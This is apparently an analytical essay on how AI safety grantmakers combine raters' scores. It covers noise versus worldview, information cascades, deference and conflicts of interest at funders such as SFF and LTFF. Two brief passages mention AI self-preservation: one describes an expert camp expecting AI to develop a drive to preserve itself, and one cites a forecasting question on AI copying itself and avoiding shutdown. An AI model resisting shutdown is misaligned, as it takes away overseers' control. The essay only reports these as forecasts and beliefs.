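A rater's score is noisy only to the extent that it would change if the same person rated the same work again. Stable differences between raters can come from worldview, but they can also come from a grudge, which would lower the same lab's score every time. At NeurIPS, each reviewer scored each paper only once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement that Cortes and Lawrence measured would have remained if the same reviewers had scored the papers again.

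Raters can also seem to disagree because they understood the question differently. A Delphi study tries to remove such misunderstandings by having experts rate, read each other's anonymous reasons and rate again. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds with 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. Even so, several experts said their ratings of risks to AI welfare mostly reflected confusion about the framing, because the scale of harms had no place for harm to an AI. A funder who saw only the spread of scores might have mistaken this confusion for a moral dispute.

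### When low agreement is reasonable

In *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012), the philosopher Carole Lee argues that researchers are too quick to treat low agreement between reviewers as a fault. Lee draws on the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists can share standards such as accuracy and simplicity and still prefer different theories, because they interpret and weigh those standards differently. Reviewers may do the same. Two reviewers could agree that Kestrel's proofs are correct but of doubtful relevance, then give the lab 8 and 4 because one cares most about rigour. Neither would be mistaken, and training both to answer 6 would hide the difference in how they weigh rigour.

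If Lee is right, some of the variation that lowers reliability is useful. Lee does not say how much, because nobody had done the analysis needed to separate reasonable disagreement from arbitrary differences.

If the argument is right, a rater who weighs rigour heavily this month should also do so next month, which researchers could test. The NIH reviewers whom Pier, Carnes and colleagues studied each scored weaknesses consistently across applications at one time, but that does not show consistency across months.

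### Six researchers and nine grants

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022) found plenty of inconsistency within individual researchers' answers. For the experiment, Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute asked six researchers to compare nine grants, including ones to MIRI, Ought, UC Berkeley and the Oxford group that became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sempere picked friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about the grants.

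The researchers estimated how much good each grant had done, compared with what would have happened without it. They expressed each estimate as a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer, and they used two methods:

- **Pairwise comparison.** They said how many times more valuable one grant was than another, and software combined the answers into a single scale.
- **A tree of comparisons.** They compared each grant with a reference grant in the same category, then compared the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work.

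After seeing both sets of results, the researchers gave their best guesses. About a month later, Sempere led an hour-long discussion of their disagreements, and they guessed again. One researcher missed the discussion and read the notes instead.

Five of the six researchers used both methods on all nine grants, which gives 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 of those pairs (42%), the researcher's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap. The most consistent researcher had one such mismatch, and the least consistent had six.

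Well-judged 90% ranges would rarely fail to overlap this often. When two ranges don't overlap, at least one must exclude the right answer. A 90% range should exclude it only 10% of the time, so at most 20% of pairs should fail to overlap. The researchers were therefore too sure of their estimates, and something in those estimates changed from one method to the other. Sempere also thought most of the ranges were too narrow. He suspected that some people had estimated a grant's expected value, which is easier to estimate precisely than the good it actually did.

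The methods may have caused some of the mismatches. For a Stanford grant on secure machine learning, four of the five researchers gave ranges that didn't overlap between the two methods, which could happen if one method pushed everybody's estimate in the same direction. The researchers also worked fast, spending 20 to 40 minutes on both methods together, or one to two minutes per estimate. An adviser who had studied a grant for days would presumably be more consistent, and Sempere recommends slower methods for important decisions.

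Before the discussion, one researcher credited the Oxford grant with 71% of the value of all nine grants. Afterwards, Sempere found the group's estimates "fairly concordant". Each researcher had about 100 units to divide among the grants, and for one grant, all six final ranges included the values from 48 to 54. But two of those ranges were wide enough to overlap with almost any estimate, one running from 0.1 to 1,000 and the other from −16 to 54.

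An hour's discussion probably wouldn't have reconciled people with opposed worldviews, so the convergence suggests that much of the original disagreement had shallower causes. The researchers may have learned facts from each other or just deferred to each other. Because they all came from Sempere's circle, they probably also shared more beliefs about AI than a typical set of raters would, so the experiment had little chance of finding a clash of worldviews, though it could easily reveal noise.

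### What SFF's tracks chose to fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's results look more like a difference in worldview than noise. MIRI and at least one other organization each got nearly all of its money from one group of recommenders. The sums below come from the fund's 2024 and 2025 results.

| Organization | Year | Main track | Freedom track | Fairness track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 2024 | $1,050,000 | $19,000 | $0 |
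| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2024 | $1,037,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| AI Objectives Institute | 2024 | $0 | $0 | $419,000 |
| Topos Institute | 2024 | $0 | $213,000 | $0 |
| Topos Institute | 2025 | $7,000 | $211,000 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | $71,000 | $352,000 | $0 |
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | $1,530,000 | $361,000 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | 2025 | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | 2025 | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 |
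| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2025 | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 |

Differences in budget don't explain the contrasts between the main and freedom tracks in 2025, when each directed $14 million to $15 million. Some of the tracks' preferences also lasted from 2024 to 2025. Of the 33 organizations that received money from at least one track in each year, 22 received the most from the same track both times. Randomly shuffling the 2025 results among the 33 would produce about 15 such matches.

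Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz sat on the freedom track in both years, so the pattern may partly reflect their personal views. The main track's publicly named members were all different in 2025, which may explain why its support for the AI Futures Project grew more than twentyfold while the freedom track's hardly changed. Alternatively, the project may have impressed recommenders on both tracks, and those on the freedom track may have left the extra funding to the main track.

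The main reason not to read SFF's allocations as ratings is that a track may give nothing to an organization its members value. In 2024 no track gave anything to Pour Demain, History Lab or The Future Society, yet the Synthetic Mean Recommender directed $194,000 to them. An average of zeros would be zero, so at least one recommender must have seen value in each. The freedom track also gave MATS nothing in either year. Its members may have thought little of MATS, or they may have trusted the main track to fund it, which it did both times.

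### Beliefs that come in clusters

If people who value one policy group highly also tend to value others highly, their answers reflect something more stable than noise. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* found this pattern in Scott Alexander's data. After excluding two questions that Alexander had added partway through the survey, the commenter found that respondents' support fell into three clusters: policy and think tanks, outreach, and technical work. Several different analyses gave broadly the same result.

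These clusters could have arisen without differences in worldview. A respondent who overestimates what one think tank can achieve will probably overestimate another. Respondents also rated everything in units of one technical researcher, so anyone with a low opinion of researchers would have given high numbers to everything else. And the answers barely changed when Alexander separated people with policy experience from people with technical experience, so any worldviews behind the clusters didn't follow people's careers.

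*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collected forecasts from 339 experts, also found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, but large differences between individuals. A quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to earn most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected them to earn less than 10%. A funder who wants a balance of worldviews would do better to ask people what they believe than to choose them by profession.

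Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between people and 49% to the uncertainty each person expressed. That 49% is not a measure of noise, because a forecaster who answers "somewhere between 10% and 40%" every month is uncertain but consistent.

Field tried to identify the worldviews themselves. Experts who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that others overstate the danger. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view expect advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself and want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

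These camps are loose. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Participants also read one of four short articles, chosen at random, and their opinions hardly changed. That suggests their views were stable, though the reading took less than five minutes and most people need longer than that to change their minds.

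Raters' worldviews could differ over facts or over values. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified the premises behind arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast. Of the premises at the root of disagreements about existential risk, about 40% concerned causes and effects, 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were value judgements. Grant raters may differ from podcast guests, but if they disagree for similar reasons, evidence could in principle settle most of their disagreements.

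### Eight weeks of argument

Even long discussion may settle very little. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Open Philanthropy gave the project $150,000. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. The worried participants were experts whom Open Philanthropy's staff and others in effective altruism had suggested.

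The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in which people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it read, made forecasts and argued. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the project, that politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the risk.

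Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it either. Participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap.

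The two groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would lead to a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being. But the worried group expected that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

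The sceptics reasoned from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried participants reasoned from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived on their continents. These differences of worldview persisted through far more discussion than Sempere's researchers had. But the institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so its experiment shows that lasting differences exist, but not how much of the ordinary disagreement between grant raters they cause.

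Differences in worldview could easily affect ratings of organizations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. A rater who expects rapid progress may therefore see five times as much risk for an organization to reduce as one who expects slow progress.

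Funders can't yet use track records to decide which worldview to trust. In a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 participants, people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers was unrelated to how much long-term risk they saw, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### How to tell worldview from noise

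To separate differences in worldview from noise, researchers would need the same people to rate the same organizations twice. They might recruit 40 raters, ask them when they expect AI to match people at most tasks and what they fear from it, and group them by their answers before any rating began. Each rater would then score 20 organizations from identical files, and score them again two months later without seeing the earlier scores. The files would stay unchanged so that score changes caused by news about an organization weren't mistaken for noise. A shorter gap would let raters repeat scores from memory and seem more consistent than they are.

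After correcting for harshness, the researchers would compare three correlations. The figures here are invented:

| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One rater, both times | 0.6 |
| Two raters with similar beliefs | 0.5 |
| Two raters with different beliefs | 0.2 |

On the simplest assumptions, noise makes up 40% of the variation in this example, because a rater's repeated scores correlate at only 0.6. Personal opinions make up another 10%, the difference between 0.6 and the 0.5 correlation between raters with similar beliefs. Beliefs that divide the groups make up 30%, the difference between 0.5 and the 0.2 correlation between raters with different beliefs. The view that everyone shares makes up the last 20%. The funder should average scores within each group but keep the groups' averages separate. If all three correlations were 0.2, raters with different beliefs would agree as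 much as before, but all of their disagreement would be noise and the funder could safely average everyone's scores. Raters with similar beliefs often have the same friends too, so the researchers would also need to record who knew whom.

Published data can't replace such a study. The closest data come from a question about AI's impact on society by 2040, which 264 experts and superforecasters answered twice, nine months apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 74% of them stayed within one point of their first answer on a scale that goes up to 10. Whether that shows steady views depends on how far apart people's answers were to begin with. If the answers followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.63 points, 74% would have stayed within a point even if everyone had swapped answers at random. AI also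 advanced during those nine months, so some people may have changed their answers because they learned something.

A quicker test would have raters score each organization twice in a single session, once assuming slow AI progress and once assuming rapid progress. If people who normally disagree gave similar scores under the same assumption, their beliefs about the speed of progress would explain the disagreement.

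Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) could also help now, because the fund lets them publish the initial and final versions of their own inputs if they protect the privacy of applicants and of colleagues who want to stay anonymous. Watson and Mowshowitz could compare the initial curves they drew in 2024 and 2025 for organizations that applied both times. Those organizations had a year to change, so the comparison would overstate the noise, but it would show which zeros meant dislike and which meant that someone else was already funding the organization.

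## Whether raters judge independently

Averaging ratings cancels noise only if raters make their mistakes independently. If twelve experts praise Kestrel Lab, but only one has studied its proofs and the other eleven have just heard that the lab is good, a donor has little more than one piece of evidence. The scores may look the same as if all twelve had studied the proofs. Economists call such a run of copied judgements an information cascade, and people in AI safety often call it a deference cascade. It can form even when every rater is honest and reasons well.

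### How sensible raters end up copying

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained this with a simple model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. Suppose an organization is equally likely to be good or bad, and raters decide in turn whether to back it. Each rater has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and sees earlier raters' verdicts, but not their evidence.

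1. The first rater follows their own evidence.
2. The second rater can work out the first rater's evidence from the verdict. If their own evidence points the same way, they agree. If it points the other way, the two pieces cancel out. Assume that the second rater then follows their own evidence.
3. If the first two verdicts differ, the third rater is in the same position as the first. If both were favourable, the third should back the organization even with evidence against it, because two good signs and one bad one still leave a 70% chance that it is good.
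4. The fourth rater knows that the third would have backed the organization anyway, so the third verdict tells them nothing. They face the same choice as the third rater and make the same decision, as does everyone after them.

The first two raters are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade is therefore wrong about 15.5% of the time (9/58). That is better than one rater's 30% error rate, so each rater gains by copying. But if eleven raters had judged separately and voted, the majority would have been wrong only about 8% of the time. In the original model, a rater with tied evidence tosses a coin, which makes the verdicts less informative and raises the share of wrong cascades to 24.7%.

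A donor who can't tell a cascade from independent judgements may become far too confident. If eleven raters back an organization independently, the odds that it is good are more than 11,000 to 1. If they spoke in turn and the later raters followed the first two, only the first two verdicts carried any information, and the odds are about 5 to 1.

When experts give their ratings in sequence, the group can do worse if the first rater is slightly better than the rest. If the first rater is right 71% of the time, all the later raters should defer to them regardless of their own evidence, so the whole group is wrong 29% of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and that US Navy courts still do something similar.

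Copying does less damage when raters can give detailed scores, because a later rater can infer more from a 6 than from a "yes". In the 2021 review's calculations, raters are 70% accurate, choose among evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1, and face a penalty that grows with the square of their error. Giving them five possible scores instead of three cuts the typical long-run error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. Three scores are worse than two, though, because everyone chooses the safe middle one and reveals nothing. A funder who offers raters only "yes", "maybe" and "no" might get a similar result.

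### How many opinions a panel is worth

Raters' errors can be related even if nobody copies anyone, for instance because they all read the same mistaken report. Suppose each rater's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two raters have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ ratings then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

With independent errors it would be $\sigma^2/n$. The panel is therefore as accurate as a smaller panel of independent raters, whose size is the effective number of opinions:

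$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

| Raters | $\rho$ = 0 | $\rho$ = 0.1 | $\rho$ = 0.3 | $\rho$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 400 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between raters' errors is $\rho$, the effective number of independent raters never exceeds $1/\rho$, however many a funder adds. At a correlation of 0.3, a survey of 400 people is less accurate than a survey of four people whose errors are independent. This seriously weakens the argument that surveys make up in numbers for what they lack in depth.

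Nobody has measured $\rho$, the correlation between raters' errors, in AI safety. It can't be calculated from one panel's scores, since raters may agree because they share an error or because they are all right. Having two panels judge the same work separately can help estimate it. In 2014, two NeurIPS committees did this and agreed less than they would have if reviewers' errors were independent. On a rough calculation, an error correlation of about 0.2 within each committee would explain the lower agreement. It would also make three reviewers about as informative as two independent ones.

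### What discussion did to four panels

The clearest evidence about discussion comes from the Wisconsin team's mock NIH panels. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes how 42 experienced reviewers, split among four panels, judged applications from the same pool of 25 cancer research projects. On each panel, three reviewers scored each application in advance. The panel then discussed the half with the best initial scores, and every member gave a final score.

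The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. By a common rule, scores are reliable if alpha is at least 0.8 and good enough for tentative conclusions if it is at least 0.67. Before the meetings, alpha among all the individual reviewers was 0.08.

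| Scores compared | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The experts in each meeting started far apart and ended near consensus, but different panels reached different conclusions, which a funder who watched only one meeting would not have seen. If none of the agreement within a panel reflected the applications' merits, as the last figure suggests, a panel of ten provided only about as much information as 1.4 independent opinions.

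Part of the convergence came from the rules. At NIH, the three assigned reviewers announce their scores before they explain them, and anyone who wants to score outside those reviewers' final range is expected to say so. Reviewers also put pressure on each other. In one panel, all three had given an application a 4, on a scale where 1 is best, when the chair remarked that the concerns were serious and that 4 was "a very high score". All three changed to 5, although nobody had learned anything new about the science. Another panel gave the same application a 3.

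Pier and colleagues found 15 such challenges to a fellow panelist's score. Panels with more challenges also had more score changes, with a correlation of 0.98, but four panels are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Agreeing on what a 4 means can be harmless, since a panel that marks everything harshly may still rank applications correctly. The first panel's final scores averaged 3.8, compared with about 3.2 in the others, and higher scores are worse. But harshness can't explain the scores for an application with the pseudonym Abel, which got a 2 from the harsh first panel, a 2.9 from the second and a 5 from the third. The fourth panel never discussed it. Before discussion, Abel's average scores from the four sets of reviewers had ranged only from 2.0 to 3.7.

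The fall in agreement between panels is less certain than it looks in the table, because the first row covers all 25 applications and the others cover only those that panels discussed. Among the discussed applications, agreement between panels was already about zero (−0.01) before discussion. On that comparison, discussion neither brought panels closer together nor moved them further apart. But for the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel averages grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points, which suggests that discussion did move panels further apart, though the result fell just short of statistical significance. Range restriction and the lack of real stakes may also have lowered agreement between panels.

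Raters who discuss an organization may also agree because they have learned the same fact. If one recommender knows that Kestrel's main proof has a gap, the other five should lower their scores when they hear about it, and their agreement would be well founded. The cascade model supports sharing evidence in this way, since late raters would almost always be right if raters could see each other's evidence as well as their verdicts.

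But if shared facts had caused most of the convergence within each panel, separate panels judging the same application should also have moved towards each other, unless each happened to learn different facts. In a Finnish experiment that Pier and colleagues cite, 30 reviewers in two panels judged the same 65 medical applications, and discussion also failed to improve reliability. Both experiments measured whether panels agreed, not whether they were right, so discussion may have improved some decisions without the researchers being able to tell. A donor who hears that a panel was unanimous should still ask whether its members agreed before they met.

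### Where copying enters AI safety ratings

People in AI safety have described some copying of each other's views. The best-documented kind concerns beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive, which affect what raters think is worth funding. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that few people who quote a date have worked it out themselves, and that everyone's views might come from the same ten or so people. In a later survey, 91 forum users said whom they deferred to about timelines. The most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next.

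Cotra and Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, and Christiano had advised it. If a grantmaker there found that the community shared the organization's view of timelines, the community may partly have been repeating that view. The respondents were volunteers, though, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because the community admires people who do.

People have also treated grants as endorsements, such as the donor who relied on Palisade Research's place on SFF's list. Donors who copy experts in this way are using ratings as intended, but an adviser would be mistaken to count their donations later as separate votes of confidence. On SFF's 2021 panel, Mowshowitz saw recommenders save hours of checking by trusting someone who knew the applicant. If several recommenders trusted the same acquaintance, their valuations included that person's opinion several times.

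Other routes are plausible, but nobody has shown how much they matter:

- **Early grants.** Terri Clark, in *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some*, an applicant's account from 2026, describes a Speculation Grant as a signal to SFF's recommenders that someone knowledgeable has vetted the project. Speculators also have reason to back what they expect the panel to like, so each side could be treating the other's guess as evidence.
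- **Shared briefings.** If all the recommenders read the same preliminary evaluation, or ask the same AI model to summarize an application, one mistake can reach every score at once. Independent voting afterwards won't remove it.
- **Discussion before scoring.** Members of Open Philanthropy's committee discussed each organization before proposing how to divide the money. Averaging their proposals would have cancelled fewer errors than averaging views they had formed alone.

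A researcher could test the first of these by showing some recommenders which applicants had an early grant and hiding this from others.

### The argument about deference

Effective altruists have debated for years how much people should defer to others. Some deference is sensible, such as trusting a doctor about medicine, because nobody can investigate every question. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Deference Culture in EA* (2022) traces the habit partly to GiveWell, which many people in the movement admire and which exists because a full-time team can judge charities better than most donors. The essay also describes frequent encounters with highly involved members who deferred even on major questions, such as which problem to work on, without having looked into them.

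A popular compromise is to keep two beliefs. *Independent impressions*, an essay on the EA Forum, defines an independent impression as what someone would believe if they ignored the fact that other people disagree, though they can still use those people's reasons. Their all-things-considered belief also takes into account what others think and how trustworthy they are. The essay recommends acting on the all-things-considered belief, being willing to report the independent impression, and always making clear which one is being reported. It gives the danger of cascades as one reason.

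One essayist, for example, thinks an unrecoverable dystopia may be more likely than human extinction. Few people who have studied these risks agree, so he gives the idea less weight when he plans his career, but he still tells people about it.

A rater who defers to wiser colleagues probably gives a more accurate score than one who doesn't. But if all twelve raters defer before they report, the funder receives nearly the same combined opinion twelve times and can't recover what each rater thought independently. The funder would do better to collect twelve independent impressions, including some foolish ones, and combine them once.

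One commenter on the essay argued that people should also act on their own impressions. If everyone acts on a similar blend of their own and others' views, they may all choose the most popular plan, whereas the choices of people who follow their own judgement will be distributed roughly as the community's opinions are. Defenders of SFF's separate budgets could make the same argument. The author replied that people's skills differ too much for this to work well, and that a community can deliberately divide its efforts among several plans.

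A more damaging objection is that people can't keep the two beliefs separate. Several commenters expected them to blur over time. Another commenter, under Clarke's essay, argued that when someone gives technical reasons for a date, listeners often use those reasons as an excuse to defer to the speaker. Clarke admitted to doing this often. If the habit is common, many sincere reports of independent impressions are secondhand, and asking raters to think for themselves won't be enough to make their ratings independent.

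### What funders can do

A funder can prevent some copying by collecting scores before raters see anyone else's. In the cascade example, the error rate would fall from 15.5% to 8% if the first eleven raters couldn't see each other's verdicts. The NIH and Finnish experiments suggest that a funder who averages these first scores and skips the meeting loses little or no reliability. No one has run such a comparison on AI safety grants. In Sempere's experiment, six researchers' estimates moved closer together after discussion, but nobody could tell whether they had become more accurate.

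Funders who value discussion can keep the scores from both before and after it. SFF already has recommenders' curves from before and after their meetings, so it could run its simulation on each set and list the grants that change. It could then ask recommenders why they changed their curves. "The lab has three years of funding in the bank" is a good reason that anyone can check. "Two people I respect had doubts" is much weaker if those two people's own curves already reflect their doubts.

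The order of a meeting is also easy to change. Raters could present their evidence before announcing a score (NIH does the reverse), and the most respected person could speak last. The model and the practice of the old courts support this order, but no experiment on grant panels appears to have tested it.

Raters can also record where their beliefs came from. Clarke's essay includes sample sentences, such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". A rating form could ask what the rater has read or used, and whose opinion they relied on. If three of twelve raters studied an organization themselves and the other nine all relied on the same outside expert, the funder should count at most four independent opinions. The method depends on raters knowing why they believe something, which Clarke's critic doubts, but even an incomplete record would reveal the most obvious duplicates.

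None of these measures helps with errors that raters shared before the process began. People who entered the field through the same courses and essays may make the same mistake even when they rate separately. Twelve raters with an error correlation of 0.3 provide as much information as 2.8 independent raters, and adding more similar raters can't raise that number above 3.3. Adding two equally accurate outsiders whose errors were unrelated to anyone else's would raise it to 4.8, provided the funder gave them enough weight. Outsiders who know less about AI risk would add less.

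Pier and colleagues suggest giving every panel a few standard applications to score, to compare how panels use the scale. An AI safety funder could learn more by randomly dividing its recommenders into two groups and having each separately discuss the same twenty applications. Comparing agreement within and between the groups, before and after discussion, would give a rough estimate of how many independent opinions the panel contains.

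## What conflicts of interest do to ratings

Raters who don't consult each other can still share a reason to rate an organization favorably, such as having worked there. AI safety is a small field, so the people who know a group best have usually worked for it, received money from it, competed with it for grants or lived with its staff. A funder can exclude all of these people, but the remaining raters will know the group mostly by reputation. If the funder keeps them, it can't tell how much of their praise comes from loyalty rather than knowledge.

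Ties can also lower scores. Paul Christiano had worked with MIRI but was also developing a rival approach to making AI safe. In its 2016 review, Open Philanthropy avoided older papers that he might have helped to write, but choosing different papers could not have removed the rivalry. He was still the most favourable adviser.

A rater may also work for an AI company, own its shares or hope to be hired there, and so have a personal interest in what happens to groups that want to slow the company down.

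### The rules funders use

On SFF's 2021 panel, the recommenders voted on each conflict of interest that one of them declared. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not fund the applicant. This exclusion hurts an applicant less at SFF than it would on a committee that votes on grants, because any other SFF recommender can still fund the applicant alone.

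SFF's sister company, SFC, also consults organizations that may compete with the applicant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that their opinions don't bind SFC, although SFC at first wrongly told recommenders that the panel could veto grants. SFC usually tells recommenders how many opinions were positive and negative, but not who gave them. This confidentiality lets a small group criticize a powerful one, but it also prevents recommenders from checking whether objections came from rivals.

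The LTFF relied more on disclosure. Its managers expected to know many of the applicants, so the *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a draft posted for public comment, would have required few managers to withdraw. The draft was meant to supplement stricter draft rules on a manager's own organization, and the table combines the two.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | What the drafts required |
|---|---|
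| Employer now, in the past year or probably soon; board seat; large financial stake | Withdraw, but may give neutral facts or argue against the grant |
| Partner now or within the past year; close relative | Withdraw |
| Earlier partner; housemate; close friend or partner who depends on the applicant for income | Make the tie public if the manager takes part and the grant goes ahead |
| Close friend (about four hours a month together); collaborator on a large project | Disclose |
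| Ordinary friend | Nothing |
| Rival, past opponent or someone the manager owes a favour | Manager's own judgement |

Before the draft, LTFF managers noted their ties in a shared spreadsheet, and their colleagues decided who should withdraw. The colleagues had always accepted the manager's own opinion, which is weak oversight, though any manager could also veto a grant. When someone with ties cast a vote that affected the result, the fund described those ties in its public report and sometimes added a second assessment by a manager with fewer ties.

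One commenter found the draft too lax and wanted close friends and active collaborators to withdraw. A defender replied that often only one or two managers understood a project well enough to assess it. The managers all worked part-time and could spend at most about an hour together on each grant, so when the expert withdrew, the grant was much less likely to be made. The commenter thought the expert could still supply facts while the others investigated more carefully, which is roughly SFF's arrangement. The LTFF's successor has a full-time team, so it has less need to let people assess their friends' projects.

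Open Philanthropy had more staff, and according to a 2025 summary of its policy, each grant investigator keeps a list of relatives, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and sources of income, and updates it at least once a year. The legal team picks out the serious conflicts and decides what to do about each. The investigator may only have to tell the people who approve the grant, or may need an independent reviewer or have to withdraw. The decision depends partly on whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available, so a tie that would disqualify someone in a large field might not do so in a small one.

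Another commenter on the LTFF's draft objected to Open Philanthropy's habit of keeping most conflicts private. Open Philanthropy mainly advised a few wealthy people who could ask for the details, whereas the LTFF's small donors could only read what the LTFF published. Outsiders who use a large funder's grants as a guide are in the same position as those small donors. The funder may have dealt with a conflict properly, but outsiders can't give the rating less weight because of a conflict they don't know about.

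### Two MIRI leaders on the 2025 panel

MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were two of the six recommenders on the main track of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2025. According to SFF, the main track recommended $46,000 for MIRI, about 0.3% of the money it directed, and the freedom track recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, about 11% of its total.

The figures don't support the idea that the main track was being overly careful not to favour two colleagues, or that the freedom track was doing them a favour. If the 2021 rule still applied, only four main-track recommenders could fund MIRI. They may have thought little of MIRI, or they may have seen that the freedom track was already funding it. The tracks also differed almost as sharply over PIBBSS, a research group that none of the publicly named recommenders led.

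Recusal stops people from sending money directly to their employer, but a rule also has to specify whether they may evaluate a separate programme connected to it. For example, SFF also recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, including $251,000 from the main track, and half of the grant passes through MIRI as the receiving charity. Outsiders can't see whether MIRI's leaders evaluated this programme, because SFF publishes totals for each track and not for each person. Three of the twelve recommenders also stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't look up their ties.

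Averaging the ratings also requires a rule for blank entries. Suppose ten recommenders value the first dollar to an organization at 10, and two others must leave the entry blank because of conflicts of interest. The average is 10 if the software skips the blanks and 8.3 if it treats them as zeros. Treating them as zeros would reduce an organization's support from SFF's Synthetic Mean Recommender just because its staff were on the panel.

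A recommender can even help an employer without funding it. Suppose A works for Kestrel Lab and has withdrawn from judging it, while B values the first dollar at 10 for another group, X, and at 8 for Kestrel. For each group, the value B places on another dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. A and B each have $50,000 to give. If A gives nothing to X, B gives X about $44,000 and Kestrel about $6,000. If A and B take turns and A gives everything to X, B switches to Kestrel sooner and gives it about $30,000. A might give to X only out of admiration, so neither the software nor the other recommenders could tell whether the choice was honest or calculated.

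### Favours from neutral colleagues

Reviewers may also favor applicants who have ties to a recused colleague. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review*, used Sweden's freedom of information law to obtain reviewers' scores for 114 applicants for medical research fellowships. Applicants with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for competence, on a 0-to-4 scale, than applicants with similar publication records but no tie. An applicant without a tie would have needed roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference.

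The Swedish Medical Research Council barred reviewers from scoring applicants they were tied to, so the higher scores came from the supposedly neutral members. The study couldn't determine whether these members were doing their colleagues a favour or had heard something good about the applicants that a publication list doesn't show.

*Persistent Nepotism in Peer-Review* (Sandström and Hällsten, 2008) repeated the analysis on later applications to the same country's medical research funder. Wennerås and Wold had reported a bias against women, but in the later applications women scored about 10% higher than comparable men. Applicants with a tie to a reviewer still got a bonus of about 15%. This bonus appeared in both sets of applications even though the effect of gender reversed, so it is less likely to be an accident of one small sample.

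SFF's recommenders have more opportunity for such favours than the Swedish reviewers did, because they argue with each other for months and each controls a budget. But they have less need to please a colleague, since each can fund an applicant that another refuses. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

### What recusal costs

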